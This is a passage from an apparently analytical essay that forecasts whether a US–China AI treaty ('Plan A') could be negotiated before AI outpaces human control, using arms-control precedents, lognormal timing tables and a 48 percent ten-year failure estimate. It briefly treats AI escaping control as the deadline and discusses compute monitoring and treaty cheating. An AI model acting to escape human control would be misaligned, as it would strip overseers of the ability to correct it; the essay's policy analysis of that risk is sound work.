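| US nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 years |

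The weighted average is about 4.5 years, but it would be about 3.3 years without the slow inspection agreements. The researcher then lowered the 4.5-year figure slightly because frightened leaders should negotiate faster, even though AI is harder to verify and international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

These averages cover only negotiations that succeeded. To allow for failure, the researcher gave a 40 percent chance that alarm would lead to serious negotiations. This combined a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek with a 70 percent chance that they would then start serious talks with China. Both figures are personal judgements, because the researcher found no good historical record to base them on. They assume that policy elites and the public in the United States and China are already alarmed, and that a group of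 AI policy specialists pushes hard for the agreement.

The range of two to eight years runs from half the central estimate to double it. If a negotiation is as likely to take half the expected time as twice the expected time (a lognormal distribution), the figures imply the following:

| Time between alarm and the deadline | Serious talks finish in time | Chance of a timely signature, including the 40% |
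|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 2% |
| 3 years | 25% | 10% |
| 4 years | 50% | 20% |
| 6 years | 83% | 33% |
| 8 years | 95% | 38% |

The last column stays below 40 percent, however much time there is, because the researcher thought serious negotiations probably would not happen. In the rows with short timelines, the main obstacle is lack of time.

### How much time is left

In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down substantially. In the summer, Kokotajlo had given Rodriguez and Cox a median estimate of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research, so the group's forecast has moved earlier. In its race scenario, superintelligence follows about a year after AI takes over programming. Together, these dates suggest a deadline for an agreement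 of around the end of 2028.

That is two years away. Even if both countries were already alarmed, the chance of a signature in time would be only 2 percent, according to the table. Evidence from 2026 suggests they are not alarmed enough. The 2023 researcher estimated about a 70 percent chance that Chinese elites would become alarmed within a year of American elites, so waiting for both could use up half of those two years.

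The chance of a timely signature depends heavily on the assumed deadline. *AI 2040* says only that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If the deadline were eight years after leaders became alarmed, the chance would be 38 percent. The largest source of disagreement about a timely deal may therefore be how fast AI will improve, even among people who agree about the politics.

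A treaty can also come after the deadline, as both treaties in *AI 2027* do. So someone who expects a treaty by 2035 and someone who thinks any useful treaty will come too late could both be right.

Inspectors need time to start work after an agreement is signed. The researcher gave a 70 percent chance that states would be following most of the agreement within six months of signature, expecting frightened governments to act before the formalities were complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature in January 1993.

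### What would have to be true

A deal arrives in time if leaders become alarmed, negotiate it and set up inspections before AI escapes their control. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the negotiation would have to be much faster than average. In *AI 2040*, a president takes office in January 2029 and concludes the deal that year.

Negotiators have moved that fast before, but usually by asking for less or by starting from earlier work. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they left out underground tests because banning those would have required inspections. Two frightened governments might do the same with AI and quickly agree to ban certain uses, with no way to check compliance.

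Another way to save time is to freeze the dangerous activity while talks continue. In November 2013, Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme and gave inspectors more access in return for some relief from sanctions. Negotiators reached the final deal 20 months later. The equivalent for AI would be a temporary halt to large training runs, which for now would probably mean shutting down data centres.

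Domestic rules could also delay the deadline. AI Futures Project estimates that American regulation could delay it by about a year before China caught up. In the table above, extending the deadline from two years to three raises the chance of a timely signature from 2 to 10 percent. That is a large improvement for something the United States can do alone, though it assumes that the extra year doesn't make leaders less worried.

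Finally, an agreement might need only one alarmed government. The 2023 researcher thought a country that badly wanted an agreement could offer a less worried one concessions, for example on trade, in return for joining. They wouldn't have to wait for alarm to spread, but it would take stricter inspections to deter the less worried country from cheating.

### How arms-control agreements began and ended

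*Introducing Plan A* treats arms control as the closest precedent for how long a deal might last. The record is mixed.

| Agreement | Main negotiations | Took effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–68, about 3 years | 1970 | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–72, about 3 years | 1975 | Still in force; the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
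| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1981–87, 6 years with a break | 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations |
| START | 1982–91, 9 years with a break | 1994 | Expired on schedule in 2009 |
| New START | 2009–10, about 1 year | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2013–15, 20 months | 2016 | The United States withdrew in May 2018 |

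New START took so little time partly because its negotiators could build on the definitions and inspection methods of the first START treaty. No such earlier treaty exists for AI chips, although pilots and shared tests could supply some of the definitions and inspection methods.

None of these agreements ended because inspectors lacked the technology to count weapons. A new president withdrew the United States from the Iran deal 28 months after it took effect. Russia suspended New START during its war in Ukraine. Modern Diplomacy's *50 Years of Nuclear Restraint Ends Tomorrow* (2026) explains that the war made talks on a successor politically difficult under Biden, and Trump then complicated matters by demanding that China take part. Both governments supported arms control in principle, but New START expired without a replacement or negotiations on one.

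Experts can also be badly wrong about which agreements will last. A 2015 analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment warned that the treaties between the United States and Russia might soon collapse. It called the progress with Iran "the only bright spot", but the Iran deal failed before any of those treaties did.

### Cheating under a treaty that survived

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon expanded its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

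In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, thirteen years after the leak.

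A chip treaty with inspectors would be harder to cheat on than the Biological Weapons Convention, and a large data centre is easier to see than a laboratory. But after the Sverdlovsk accident, Moscow denied strong evidence of a violation for thirteen years, longer than Plan A's entire schedule from the deal to superintelligence. The convention stayed in force throughout, so an agreement's survival is weak evidence that the parties are keeping to it.

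### The 48 percent estimate

*Deal Decline*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, examines how the project's own agreement might fail. According to Friedman, the project estimated a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This is close to the roughly 50 percent implied by the team member's estimate that a breakdown by 2040 was about five times as likely as a successful covert project (10 percent).

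In the group's accounts of how Plan A could go wrong, the monitoring often works but people fail to act on it, a problem that better chip tracking would do little to fix. Regulators may defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials may approve a risky AI system because they want their own country's work to succeed, or a leader may decide to push ahead openly and dare the other countries to stop it.

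A shift in power could also break the deal. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's (1.25^10). China would have good reason to leave long before then. The plan would limit growth in both countries to prevent this, but they could also argue about those limits. Friedman makes the general point that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as its position changes.

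The plan's own deterrent, mutually assured compute destruction, is another risk. The outside critic of the AI Futures Project's plan suggests that China might start the destruction deliberately if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Friedman adds that either side might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing the chance.

War games give some support to the pessimism. One researcher who has taken part in several war games about a similar arrangement says it often broke down. But players in a short game may take risks that real governments would avoid.

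Two of the six agreements in the table (33 percent), the Iran deal and the Biological Weapons Convention, had collapsed or suffered a serious violation within ten years of taking effect. That rate is somewhat lower than the 48 percent estimate, but six hand-picked cases can't establish a reliable rate, and none of them required a country to hold back its most valuable industry. For a far more demanding agreement, 48 percent seems reasonable and may even be optimistic.

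### From ten years to one

If the risk of failure were the same every year, a 48 percent chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk of:

1 − 0.52^(1/10) = 0.063, or about 6.3 percent

At that rate, the deal would have a 72 percent chance of lasting five years and about an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040.

The true risk probably varies from year to year. The Iran deal shows that a change of president can endanger an agreement. A deal signed in 2029 would face American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If all of the risk came from those two elections, each would have a 28 percent chance of ending or crippling the deal. A law passed by Congress might be more likely to survive an election than a president's personal promise.

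The risk could also fall with time. Plan A expects better lie detectors and AI auditors in the late 2030s, which would make secret cheating harder, but cheaper training would make it easier. Nobody knows which will matter more, so a constant rate is a convenient middle assumption with little evidence behind it.

### The chance of a deal that lasts

The authors of *AI 2040* give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Multiplying by the 52 percent chance that it is still sound after ten years gives:

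- Low end: 0.03 × 0.52 = 0.016, or about 1.6 percent
- High end: 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.078, or about 7.8 percent

With Kokotajlo's August figure of 18 percent, the result would be about 9.4 percent.

This calculation assumes that the 48 percent applies only if the deal happens, and that it is the same for the authors who gave 3 percent as for those who gave 15. An author who is pessimistic about politics might expect both a low chance of a deal and a short life for it, which would make the low end even lower. But the deal is most likely if both governments are badly frightened, and frightened governments might also keep to it for longer. Both numbers come from the same group, so if the group is too optimistic about cooperation, both could be too high.

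The result applies only to Plan A. An agreement to count chips without limiting anyone would be easier to sign and would give the parties less reason to leave, so it should be more likely to be reached and to last ten years. But it would do much less to slow a race.

A deal could be valuable even if it fails within ten years. At a constant risk of 6.3 percent a year, it would hold for an average of about 7.3 of its first ten years, which is a long time for safety research. The danger is that when it ends, the AI race could resume quickly and with far more chips than before the deal. Modern Diplomacy notes that deploying hundreds more nuclear warheads would take the United States or Russia at least a year after New START, but a renewed AI race could begin much sooner.
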